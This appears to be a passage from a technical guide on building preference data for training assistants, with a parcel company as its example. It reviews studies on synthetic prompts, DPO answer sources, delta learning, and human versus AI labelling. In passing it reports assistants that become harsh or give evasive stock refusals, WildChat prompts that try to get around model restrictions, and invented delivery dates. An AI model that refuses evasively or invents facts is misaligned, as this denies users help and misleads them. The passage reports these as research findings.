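| Task | Untrained | SFT only | Reinforcement learning only | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning how to restack blocks | 7.4 | 20.2 | 17.0 | 37.0 |
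| Checking such a plan | 56.2 | 66.0 | 72.4 | 38.0 |
| StrategyQA (questions that need several facts) | 72.2 | 62.4 | 70.9 | 65.8 |
| Knowledge Crosswords (filling gaps in linked facts) | 50.8 | 29.6 | 50.9 | 37.7 |
| Proscript (ordering the steps of everyday tasks) | 55.4 | 46.0 | 33.6 | 37.3 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 45.3 | 40.5 | 46.0 | 40.7 |

The largest gain was in restacking blocks, which closely resembles the training problems. Each arrangement of the blocks can be treated as a point and each permitted move as a link, so a plan is a path from one point to another. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on synthetic problems transfers best to tasks with a similar structure. A similar structure did not guarantee improvement, though, since the model that planned best had become much worse at checking plans. On StrategyQA and Knowledge Crosswords, SFT on the graph problems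 caused most of the drop in scores, while reinforcement learning without SFT barely changed them.

Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 36.5% for the last column, even though five of the eight scores fell. They averaged the relative changes, so the fivefold rise in the planning score outweighs the other changes. The average score fell by almost 5 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen on 300, 1,200 or 6,000 real examples from six of the benchmarks before adding reinforcement learning on graph problems. The added stage did not significantly improve any of the 18 resulting scores. The eight tasks are only loosely "real", since few people ask an assistant to restack blocks. For the parcel company, a generated problem is most likely to help if it has the same structure as a task customers need done, such as working out which delivery options meet a deadline.

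### Comparing generated prompts with real traffic

To measure how far its generated prompts have drifted, the parcel company needs a random sample of its own recent messages, with personal details removed, and a sample of generated ones. Public collections are a poor substitute because people write differently to different products. *Search Arena* (2025), for instance, found that prompts in WildChat were longer than those people wrote to chatbots with web search, and attributed the difference to what the users wanted. Where the comparison requires human judgement, the company should mix the two samples and hide each message's source.

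**Length** is the easiest property to compare. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared real and generated questions for a system that answers from a university's documents. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the real ones 6.8. A randomly chosen generated question is longer than a randomly chosen real one at least 92% of the time.

However, averages can hide a mismatch. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compared 1,000 real queries to a Danish search system with three generated sets. One generated set, made of keywords, averaged 6.5 words per query, close to the real average of 7.0, but only 0.2% of its queries were a single word, compared with 8.8% of the real ones. The company should therefore compare the whole distribution of lengths and read the longest messages itself. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), the longest WildChat prompts the researchers inspected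 were mostly attempts to get around a model's restrictions, coding requests, and writing tasks with large blocks of pasted text. A generator is unlikely to produce prompts like these unless someone asks for them.

A spelling checker can count typing errors per hundred words, but someone has to review the results because it will also flag street and product names. Recording whether each message is a full sentence is also useful, since only 21.0% of the real Danish queries were well-formed sentences.

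People have to read the messages to find **several requests in one message**, because a message like "Where is it and can you send it to my office instead" contains two requests and no punctuation. With 200 messages from each source, the margin of error is about 5.5 points for a share of 20% and about 3 points for a share of 5%, so the company could detect a difference between 20% and 5% but not a difference of 2 points.

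**Missing context** needs a definition that fits the product. Here it could be the share of messages that lack a tracking number when the answer depends on one. That share may be high. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model labelled more than 75% of 500 WildChat queries as underspecified. However, the sample contained only queries of 15 to 100 characters, which leave little room for detail. Users' follow-up messages can later show which missing details mattered.

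For **topic spread**, the company can sort both samples into the same categories and compare the shares with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the topic shares in the real and generated samples, and $M$ is their average. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and grows as they diverge. Two samples of real messages will differ a little by chance, so the company should calculate the same figure for two random samples of real messages as a baseline.

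The mix of topics can drift in either direction, becoming too even or too concentrated. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, class schedules made up 27.0% of the students' real questions but only 8.3% of the generated ones, so the generator had spread its questions too evenly. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared benchmark questions about climate with real ones and found that the benchmarks concentrated on atmospheric science and climate processes, while people asked about many other topics.

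These comparisons show how generated messages differ from real ones, but not which differences make the company's assistant worse. To find out, the company can correct one difference at a time, retrain the assistant, and test it on real messages kept out of training. For example, it could delete tracking numbers from generated messages until the share without one matches real traffic.

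## Choosing responses: who should write the answers being compared

Once the parcel company has its prompts, it needs at least two answers to each. It has to choose the source of those answers carefully, because Gao and Yang's win rates depended heavily on which model wrote them.

The company can sample both answers from the assistant it is training. This is cheap, but the chosen answer can't be better than the assistant's best attempt. A stronger model can write better answers. The company can also collect answers from several models and have a judge rank them, as UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset, did with 17 models (Wang, Chen et al., 2025, *More is Less*). People can write the answers too. The company's support staff know things that no model does, such as which depots close early on Fridays, but their time is expensive. Some datasets instead use existing forum comments as answers.

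The company can also combine sources, for example by taking the chosen answer from a stronger model and the rejected one from its own assistant. The assistant will learn whatever distinguishes the two sources, including differences unrelated to quality.

### What DPO learns from two sources

Pan and colleagues worked out which model would minimise the DPO loss completely. Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the source of the chosen answers replies to prompt $x$ with answer $y$, and let $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ be the same probability for the source of the rejected answers. The ideal tuned model is then

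$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The symbol $\propto$ means the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Answers that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected gain probability relative to the others, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the change larger.

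One way to see why is to count pairs. Take two answers, $a$ and $b$, that either source might write. Pairs with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected turn up in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and pairs the other way round in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. Among all these pairs, the share with $a$ chosen is

$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b) + \pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}\right)$$

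This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ as the reward. DPO's reward is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and setting the two equal gives the ideal model above. The calculation doesn't depend on whether $a$ is a better answer than $b$.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, for a given prompt, the chosen and rejected answers come independently from their two sources. This holds if one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, but not if a judge picks the better of two answers, because whether an answer is chosen then depends on the other answer.

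Suppose that answers differ only in whether they have a certain feature, and that $\beta = 1$. The odds of the feature are the probability that an answer has it divided by the probability that it doesn't. The tuned model's odds equal the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds among chosen answers and divided by the odds among rejected ones.

| What differs | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Reference model | Ideal tuned model |
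|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses bullet points | 80% | 40% | 50% | 86% |
| Is correct (weak sources) | 60% | 40% | 70% | 84% |
| Is correct (better sources) | 90% | 70% | 70% | 90% |

The odds of using bullet points are 1 for the reference model, 4 for the chosen answers and 2/3 for the rejected ones. The tuned model's odds are therefore 6, a probability of 86%, so it uses bullet points more often than either source did. This happens even if nobody prefers bullet points, as long as the source of the chosen answers uses more of them.

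Weak sources can improve a stronger model by the same arithmetic. Both weak sources are correct less often than the reference model, but the tuned model is correct 84% of the time because it moves further in the direction in which the two sources differ.

With the better sources, the gap is again 20 points and the result is 90%. This matches the chosen answers because the rejected answers are as good as the reference model's own, so the two cancel. A 20-point gap also raises the odds more near the top of the scale. Going from 40% to 60% multiplies the odds by 2.25, while going from 70% to 90% multiplies them by 3.9.

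Real training falls far short of these ideal solutions because it ends after a limited number of steps and because a model can't change the probability of one answer without affecting similar ones. Developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1, according to Pan and colleagues. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power, and the ideal model trained on the weak sources would be correct more than 99.9% of the time. Real models improve far less than that, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size.

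### Learning from weak answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if both are worse than its own. In one test, which closely resembles the bullet-point case, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct initially used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen answer and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO with the chosen and rejected answers swapped reduced the average to 1.1.

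Their main experiment used the recipe for Tülu 3. The developers of Tülu 3 had collected answers, mostly from strong models, to 271,000 prompts and paid roughly $10,000 to have GPT-4o score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, which has 8 billion parameters. They replaced the answers with those of two small models from the same family, always labelling the larger model's answer as chosen. The scores in the table are averages over 11 benchmarks.

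| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting SFT model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | several models | 63.0 |

Training on the best weak pairs worked as well as training on the original Tülu 3 data, even though the original chosen answers were better. GPT-4o rated those answers 4.44 out of 5, compared with 3.98 for the chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 3B. The approach also worked for a second starting model, OLMo 2 7B, which scored 55.0 when trained on the weak pairs and 54.8 when trained on its own developers' data.

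Qwen 2.5 3B is weaker than the starting model only on average, though. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen scored 63.1% and the starting model 31.2%, so when DPO raised the starting model's score to 42.6%, it was training on responses from a model much better at math. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, gives better evidence for the hypothesis. Qwen scored 64.0% there and the starting model 71.3%, but the tuned model reached 78.6%. On BigBench-Hard and DROP, two other benchmarks where Qwen was far behind, the tuned model gained less than a point.

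Imitating weak answers can make a model worse, even when training on comparisons between them does not. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues removed stronger models' answers from UltraFeedback and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the rest. Its average over eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 56.1 after SFT on the chosen answers, but rose slightly, to 64.5, after DPO on the pairs.

Geng and colleagues paired the seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, in all 21 possible ways to see how much better the chosen answers have to be than the rejected ones. The trained model's performance improved as the gap in GPT-4o's ratings grew to about 0.55 points out of 5, then levelled off. Training made the model worse when the chosen answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. In those two runs, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell.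 The researchers suspect that training was pushing the model away from rejected answers that were much better than its own.

### When better chosen answers help

Pan and colleagues started from the same Tülu 3 SFT model and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They collected five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and used a large reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low or worst. They then paired the answers for training, varying the rank of one answer in the pair at a time.

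When the worst answer was always the rejected one, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the chosen answer improved from low quality to the best. The rejected answer mattered less: when the best answer was always chosen, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever answer was rejected. The pattern was similar with about 4,600 prompts from Open Assistant 2, another public collection.

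Improving the chosen answer while always rejecting the worst one also widens the quality gap between them, so the first comparison doesn't separate the effect of better chosen answers from the effect of a wider gap. Pan and colleagues therefore built datasets with similar gaps but chosen answers of different quality. Better chosen answers raised the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0% when the gap was large, and from 21.3% to 28.4% when it was small. When they kept the same chosen answers and roughly doubled the gap by using worse rejected ones, the win rate rose only from 31.6% to 33.0%.

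The ratio formula alone doesn't explain this asymmetry, because in the two-way examples above, doubling the odds among chosen answers has the same effect as halving them among rejected ones. Pan and colleagues point out that real answers vary in many more ways. If the source of the chosen answers almost never writes a certain kind of bad answer, the ratio for that kind is already close to zero, and making such answers more common among the rejected ones changes little.

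The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Even training on pairs of low and worst answers roughly doubled Pan and colleagues' AlpacaEval win rate, from 12.7% before DPO to 25.8%, as delta learning would predict. The quality of the chosen answers also mattered much less on other benchmarks. Changing the chosen answers from low to best raised IFEval scores by 0.9 points and scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 1.1. A gain of 10.7 points on AlpacaEval alone would add only about one point to an 11-benchmark average like the one Geng and colleagues used.

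That can't be the whole explanation, because the weak Qwen pairs also did well on AlpacaEval, scoring 36.1% compared with 32.8% for the original Tülu 3 data. The quality of the chosen answers relative to the student's probably matters too. Geng and colleagues found that better chosen answers helped until they were about as good as the student's own, after which improvements added little to the average. Qwen 2.5 3B was about as good as the student overall and better on AlpacaEval. The gap may matter less in Pan and colleagues' data because most of their pairs were past the point where Geng and colleagues saw the gains level off. The two groups scored answers on different scales, so we can't check this by comparing the published gaps.

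Whether weak chosen answers help or hurt can depend on where the rejected answers come from. Suppose the parcel company's assistant is correct 70% of the time, and the company trains it to prefer answers from a model that is correct 60% of the time over its own. With $\beta = 1$, perfect training would produce an assistant that is correct 60% of the time. In an experiment of this kind, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer a 3B Llama model's answers to its own, and its average score fell from 63.9 to 63.2. When they reversed the labels, so that the 8B model's own answers were preferred, its average rose from 63.9 to 64.3.

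Pan and colleagues proved that if the chosen answers are fixed and the rejected ones always come from the current version of the model, DPO with a small $\beta$ is approximately SFT on the chosen answers, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. When they tried both methods on the best UltraFeedback answers, the AlpacaEval win rates were 37.6% for DPO and 35.8% for SFT. In this set-up, the company would gain little by using DPO instead of SFT, and the chosen answers would have to be good.

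### Delta learning in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI used delta learning to train the reasoning models in Olmo 3, its family of open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B made the models worse. The institute instead used DPO, with those answers as the chosen responses and much worse answers as the rejected ones.

For the 32B model, DPO raised the score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition from 66.2% to 70.7% and the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 75.8% to 81.9%. The IFEval score fell from 83.9% to 80.6%, but reinforcement learning later raised it to 89.0%. The developers found that reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT.

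Olmo 3's developers adopted the emphasis on contrast without relying on weak chosen answers. The chosen answers came from Qwen3 32B, which scored higher than the 32B Olmo model did before DPO on nearly every benchmark in the Olmo 3 report. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether a model can learn from answers worse than its own, but it does show that DPO can extract something from good answers that SFT can't. It doesn't show that a fixed pair of models is better than a pool of models with a judge. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Olmo 3's developers found the two kinds of data complementary.

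### The model's own answers

Suppose the parcel company's assistant tends to invent delivery dates. If two Qwen models write all the pairs and neither invents dates, no rejected answer will contain the mistake, so DPO will not directly train the assistant to make it less often. If the company samples some answers from the assistant, the invented dates will appear in the data, and a judge can reject them.

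Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) made this argument precise in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. In their analysis, a training step makes an answer more likely if it wins more of its comparisons in the data than the current model predicts, and less likely if it wins fewer. An answer that never appears in the data gets no signal, whether it is excellent or mistaken. Many models can therefore minimise the DPO loss equally well while treating unseen answers differently.

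The analysis treats every answer as separate, but real models don't. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the chosen answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as predicted, and unrelated answers barely changed. But an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. With many pairs, these side effects can work against each other, and many chosen answers became less likely. They offer this as a partial explanation for the falling probabilities that Lambert describes. Because training on one answer also affects similar ones, answers from other models can still help correct a mistake they don't contain, if they contain something similar enough.

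Repeatedly training a model on fresh samples of its own answers was an established approach by 2024, and Pan and colleagues cite Tajwar and others (2024) as an example. Kim and colleagues tested two rounds of it, again with the Tülu 3 SFT model. In the first round, they replaced the chosen answers in UltraFeedback with the model's own answers that a reward model scored highest, and trained on the result. In the second, they sampled new answers from the tuned model and trained it again.

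The first-round model won 52.7% of comparisons against a model trained on the original data. The second-round model won 52.1% against the first-round model and 58.6% against the model trained on the original data. The gain from each round is small, since distinguishing 52.7% from 50% takes about 1,300 comparisons, but the combined gain is more convincing. The new chosen answers were written by the model itself and were also the highest-scoring of several attempts, so the gain may come from their quality rather than their source.

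Picking the best of several samples helps most when the model still has a lot to learn. Kim and colleagues showed this in a simplified setting where each answer is a single number and the best answer is a target value. When the model is far from the target, the best of several samples is much closer than a typical one and gives a stronger training signal. The advantage is less clear when the model is already close.

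Pan and colleagues tested smaller amounts of on-policy data by replacing 10% or 20% of an existing dataset with pairs whose rejected answers came from the model in training. With either percentage, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 34.5% to about 39% when the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8% to between 27% and 28% when they were poor. On-policy answers therefore added to the benefit of good chosen answers but did not make up for poor ones. However, with good chosen answers, the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell by about 2 points.

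Pan and colleagues didn't try larger shares of on-policy data because earlier work had found that too much can make training unstable. A model that learns mostly from its own samples may also produce less varied answers. But DPO can work without on-policy data, as it did in Geng and colleagues' main experiment, where other models wrote all the answers.

### Differences that reveal the source

If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, anything that distinguishes their writing also predicts the label. Curci and colleagues measured how well. Suppose a feature appears in a share $p_c$ of chosen answers and $p_r$ of rejected ones. Someone who sees only that feature, and guesses when both answers or neither have it, can pick out the chosen answer with accuracy

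$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If one model writes the chosen answers and another writes the rejected ones, a difference in their formatting can reveal which answer was chosen. When 80% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected answers have bullet points, picking the answer with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, is right 70% of the time. More data from the same two models won't reduce that accuracy. An average over all prompts can hide this pattern if one model uses more bullet points in answers about customs and the other uses more in answers about refunds, because the differences can cancel out.

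Real pairs of models can be much easier to tell apart. Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the formatting of answers to school mathematics problems, using features such as bold text and hash marks but not length. Given a chosen answer and a rejected one, the classifier scored the chosen answer higher 83% of the time for a pair of OLMo 2 models, and every time for another pair of models.

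They also compared answers from a single pair of models with OLMo 2's original data, which used a pool of models and an LLM judge. Training the 1B OLMo 2 SFT model on the original data raised its average over four benchmarks by 4.8 points. With the same prompts but answers from a single pair, the average barely changed (−0.1 points, averaged over several pairs). During training, models learned to order the single-pair answers correctly much more often than the pooled ones, even though they improved less on the benchmarks, as one would expect if they were learning to recognise which model wrote each answer.

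Curci and colleagues then drew answers from nine models and used the models' benchmark scores, rather than a judge, to decide which answer to label as chosen. Compared with single pairs, this improved the average score of three of the four models they trained, though all four still gained less than with the original data. Gemma 2 2B's gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. The researchers didn't remove the stylistic differences directly, so the evidence that style caused the poor results is indirect.

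These results are hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' success on OLMo 2 7B. The two studies used different model pairs, benchmarks and student sizes. In some of Curci and colleagues' pairs, such as Gemma 2 27B over 9B, both models were also far stronger than a 1B student, which Geng and colleagues suspected could cause harm. That doesn't explain why Qwen3 4B over 0.6B also did poorly. Fixed pairs are cheap, but they may not work as well for the parcel company as a pool of models.

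In safety training, combining sources can do more damage. Wang and colleagues trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on preference pairs for the same 10,000 safety-related prompts, changing only how they made the pairs. They sent each model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o judge the replies. The table shows the percentage of replies that received the worst rating for three of the models.

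| Source of the pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer chosen, the model's own rejected | 56 | 52 | 66 |
| Best and worst answers from 11 models | 30 | 5 | 39 |
| Best and worst of the model's own answers | 16 | 3 | 29 |

Pairing GPT-4o's answers with the model's own gave far worse safety results than using the model's own answers on both sides. Part of the difference may come from the labels. In the first row, GPT-4o's answer was always the chosen one, even when the model's own was just as safe, whereas a reward model picked the best and worst answers in the last two rows. Comparing the last two rows is therefore fairer. With 100 requests, a 10-point difference for one model could be chance, but the model's own answers gave the safest result for all six models.

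When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple classifier could separate chosen from rejected answers almost perfectly. This fits the way DPO weights pairs, because a pair has little further influence once the model can order it correctly by style alone, even if the model has learned nothing about safety. An ideal solution would reflect the differences in both style and safety, but in practice training can stop after the model learns style, the easier of the two.

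Wang and colleagues could not identify which surface differences were responsible. With a dataset that paired the chosen answers from the original safety data with the model's own answers, 51% of replies received the worst rating. The share was 49% when they matched the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers, 60% when they removed stray formatting, and 53% when they matched relevance to the prompt. When they compared the same sources on general prompts, average scores on five standard benchmarks differed by at most about 2 points. Those benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so they might not detect a change in how a model writes to users.

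Before training, the parcel company can run a similar check on its own pairs by training a simple classifier to predict the label from features that shouldn't matter, such as bullet points, greetings or sign-offs. If the classifier does well, the company can have each source write both chosen and rejected answers, so that style no longer reveals the label. However, Wang and colleagues found that models were safest when a classifier could separate the answers moderately well, so the company shouldn't try to make its pairs as hard to separate as possible. Models may learn little from pairs with almost no visible difference.

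## Choosing labels: human annotators or AI judges, at equal number and equal cost

The parcel company now has two answers to every prompt and must mark one as chosen. It can pay people to do this or use an LLM judge, which costs about a hundredth as much. Whether the cheaper labels are good value depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes.

### How noise and bias change what a model learns

Suppose careful readers compare answers that ask for a missing tracking number with answers that guess a delivery date, and prefer the ones that ask 90% of the time. The company hires a less careful annotator, who gets a random 20% of the labels the wrong way round. The answers that ask for the number now win

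$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$$

of the time. More generally, if $p$ is the true win rate and $\eta$ is the share of flipped labels, then

$$p_{\text{observed}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2\eta)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The flipped labels shrink the better answers' lead over 50% from 40 points to 24. The company can make up for the noise by buying roughly $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many here. OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, as they would if each flipped about 16% of labels at random. That much noise would require about 2.2 times as many labels.

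Collecting more labels doesn't correct a judge's bias. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' rewards determines how often each wins, so bias acts like extra reward for one of them. Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by 1.0 on this scale. An unbiased judge would pick the short answer $\sigma(1.0) = 73\%$ of the time. If the judge's bias adds 1.5 to the long answer's reward, the short answer wins only $\sigma(1.0 - 1.5) = 38\%$ of the time. With 100 such pairs, the company would measure 38% with a margin of error of about 10 points. With 10,000 pairs, the margin would shrink to about 1 point, and the company would be more confident in the wrong conclusion that the long answer is better.

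The judge's overall accuracy may not reveal this. The judge picks the better answer 92% of the time when that answer is longer and 38% of the time otherwise, which averages to 65% if each case makes up half of all pairs. An unbiased annotator who flips 17% of labels is also right 65% of the time. Training on the annotator's labels still favours better answers, but training on the judge's labels favours longer answers more strongly than better ones.

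Asking the same judge repeatedly and keeping the majority answer makes its bias worse. Banerjee and colleagues did this with 32 votes on each pair. In the example above, if the votes were independent, the longer answer would win the majority about 89% of the time, compared with 62% with a single vote. Voting removes the judge's random mistakes, including those that favoured the short answer.

A few human labels may be enough to expose the problem. The company could have people label 300 pairs in which one answer is much longer than the other. If the judge picked the longer answer in 80% of them and people picked it in 55%, the difference would be far larger than the margin of error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind these methods, describes recent work on combining many biased AI labels with a small amount of good human data, including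 guarantees for recovering people's preferences.

### Human and AI labels at equal number

Anthropic's early work on AI feedback shows that human labels can be biased too. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. For harmlessness, they had a language model label another 182,831 pairs, each according to one of 16 written principles. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both qualities.

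The test didn't compare human and AI labels fairly. When Anthropic collected its human labels, it asked workers only to choose the more harmless answer, and they often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new evaluation, it told workers to prefer answers that explained the objection. The human labels were therefore based on an older standard than the evaluation. The assistant trained on AI labels also had an extra stage of SFT, in which it learned from answers that a model had criticised and rewritten.

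The AI labels also had faults. With too much training, the assistant became harsh or added stock reassurances to its refusals. Bai and colleagues reduced this by rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction, which is much easier than retraining annotators and paying them to label everything again. They also got much better results when they trained on the probability the judge gave to each answer, such as 60%, than when they rounded it to a definite choice. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and the assistant's answers became more extreme, but limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% helped.

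Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) ran the cleaner experiment in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They had Google's PaLM 2 Large relabel pairs from existing human preference data for Reddit summaries and dialogue. They gave it each pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel position bias. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, used each to tune a much smaller PaLM 2 model, and asked people to rank the answers.

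| Comparison | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against SFT only | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against SFT only | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between human and AI labels is statistically significant. In a separate test on harmful requests, people rated 88% of answers harmless from the model trained on AI labels and 76% from the model trained on human labels.

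PaLM 2 Large reached this result even though it agreed with the human labels on 78% of the summaries and about 69% of the helpful dialogues. Much of the disagreement is probably noise in the human labels, since people agreed with one another on 73% to 77% of the summaries. A judge the same size as the model being trained agreed with the human labels on 62.7% of the summaries, yet its labels produced a model that beat SFT 68% of the time. This is what one would expect if most of the small judge's mistakes were random. But when Lee and colleagues trained two models on AI labels that differed only in how often they agreed with people, the model whose labels agreed more often did significantly better.

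The experiment shows that AI labels can match those of ordinary annotators on fairly simple tasks. It doesn't compare them with expert labels, and Lee and colleagues still recommend trained human experts for medicine, law and employment.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a much wider range of data in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They used DPO to train Tülu 2 13B separately on each of 14 preference datasets, then averaged each trained model's scores across six categories, including reasoning, coding, truthfulness and safety. The table shows some of the results.

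| Dataset | Source of the labels | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | – | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | website visitors | 34,269 | 51.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, human | annotators | 9,686 | 56.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| HelpSteer | annotators | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| Anthropic HH (helpful and harmless dialogues) | crowdworkers | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback, one overall score | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 60.3 |
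| UltraFeedback, average of several scores | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 |

Synthetic datasets generally scored higher, but the datasets differ in prompts, answers and size as well as labels. The two AlpacaFarm sets come closer to comparing labels alone. They scored almost the same, though the set labeled by GPT-4 was twice as large.

The results give more guidance on how to collect labels. HelpSteer did as well as Anthropic HH with about a seventeenth of the pairs. Its annotators gave each answer separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average counted as chosen. For UltraFeedback, the same method gave slightly better results than a single overall score for the same answers. The company can use this method with both human annotators and AI judges by asking separately whether an answer is correct, complete and polite.

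Chatbot Arena's low average comes almost entirely from safety, where the score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. Without that category, the average would have risen slightly, from 49.8 to 50.2. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. Labels from real people made the model better at following instructions but worse on safety, which the company would also care about.

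According to Lambert, later studies with broader tests, including reasoning tasks, found it best to send a set of difficult pairs to people and most of the rest to an AI judge. Developers also use rubrics, lists of criteria written for each prompt, to tell a judge what a good answer must contain. Lambert recommends AI feedback for a first attempt and expects larger operations to add human feedback eventually. He notes, however, that nobody has studied whether human data gives developers finer control over real products.

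### What a fixed budget buys

Comparing equal numbers of labels leaves out the main advantage of AI labels, which is their lower cost. Banerjee and colleagues therefore gave each kind of data the same budget. They trained three base models, Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, for helpful dialogue and summarising Reddit posts. For each model, they used SFT on the chosen answers, then DPO on the pairs.

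The human data for dialogue came mainly from HelpSteer3, in which annotators with explicit guidelines compared answers from AI assistants. HelpSteer3 is part of an NVIDIA series that Lambert ranks as the largest recent source of open human preference data. The human data for summaries came from OpenAI's 2020 TL;DR comparisons. For the synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model wrote user messages from persona descriptions and then wrote two answers to each. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model labelled each pair.

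A human pair cost an estimated $1.30, based on a 2022 Anthropic project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 conversations. A synthetic pair cost about $0.010 for dialogue and $0.019 for summaries, almost all of it for labelling. Writing all the dialogues cost about $16, while judging each of them 32 times cost $1,053 in total. With one judgement per pair, a dialogue pair would have cost about $0.0005.

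| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic dialogues | Synthetic summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | – | – |

At $400, the company can choose between 307 human dialogues and about 39,200 synthetic ones. If the human labels are perfect and the AI labels contain only random mistakes, the formula for noise implies that the AI labels would have to be wrong 46% of the time before the whole set was as uninformative as the 307 human labels. Only a bias, or some other fault in the synthetic prompts and answers, could therefore make human labels the better buy at this price.

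The results fit this calculation. Banerjee and colleagues used an LLM judge to compare each model's answers with the chosen answers in a test set of 2,048 prompts. On dialogue, most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, while models trained on human data from HelpSteer3 stayed close to the untrained baseline up to $1,000. At $13,000, human data did better than the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but worse for Olmo. They tested no budgets between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may have matched synthetic data for much less than $13,000.

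On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama's win rate reached 72% with synthetic pairs and 59% with $13,000 worth of human ones. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% with 230 human pairs, and recovered to 42% only with 6,000. With 12,000 pairs, which would cost $15,600, it was 53%, still well below the best synthetic result. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset can damage an ability the model already has before there is enough data to improve it.

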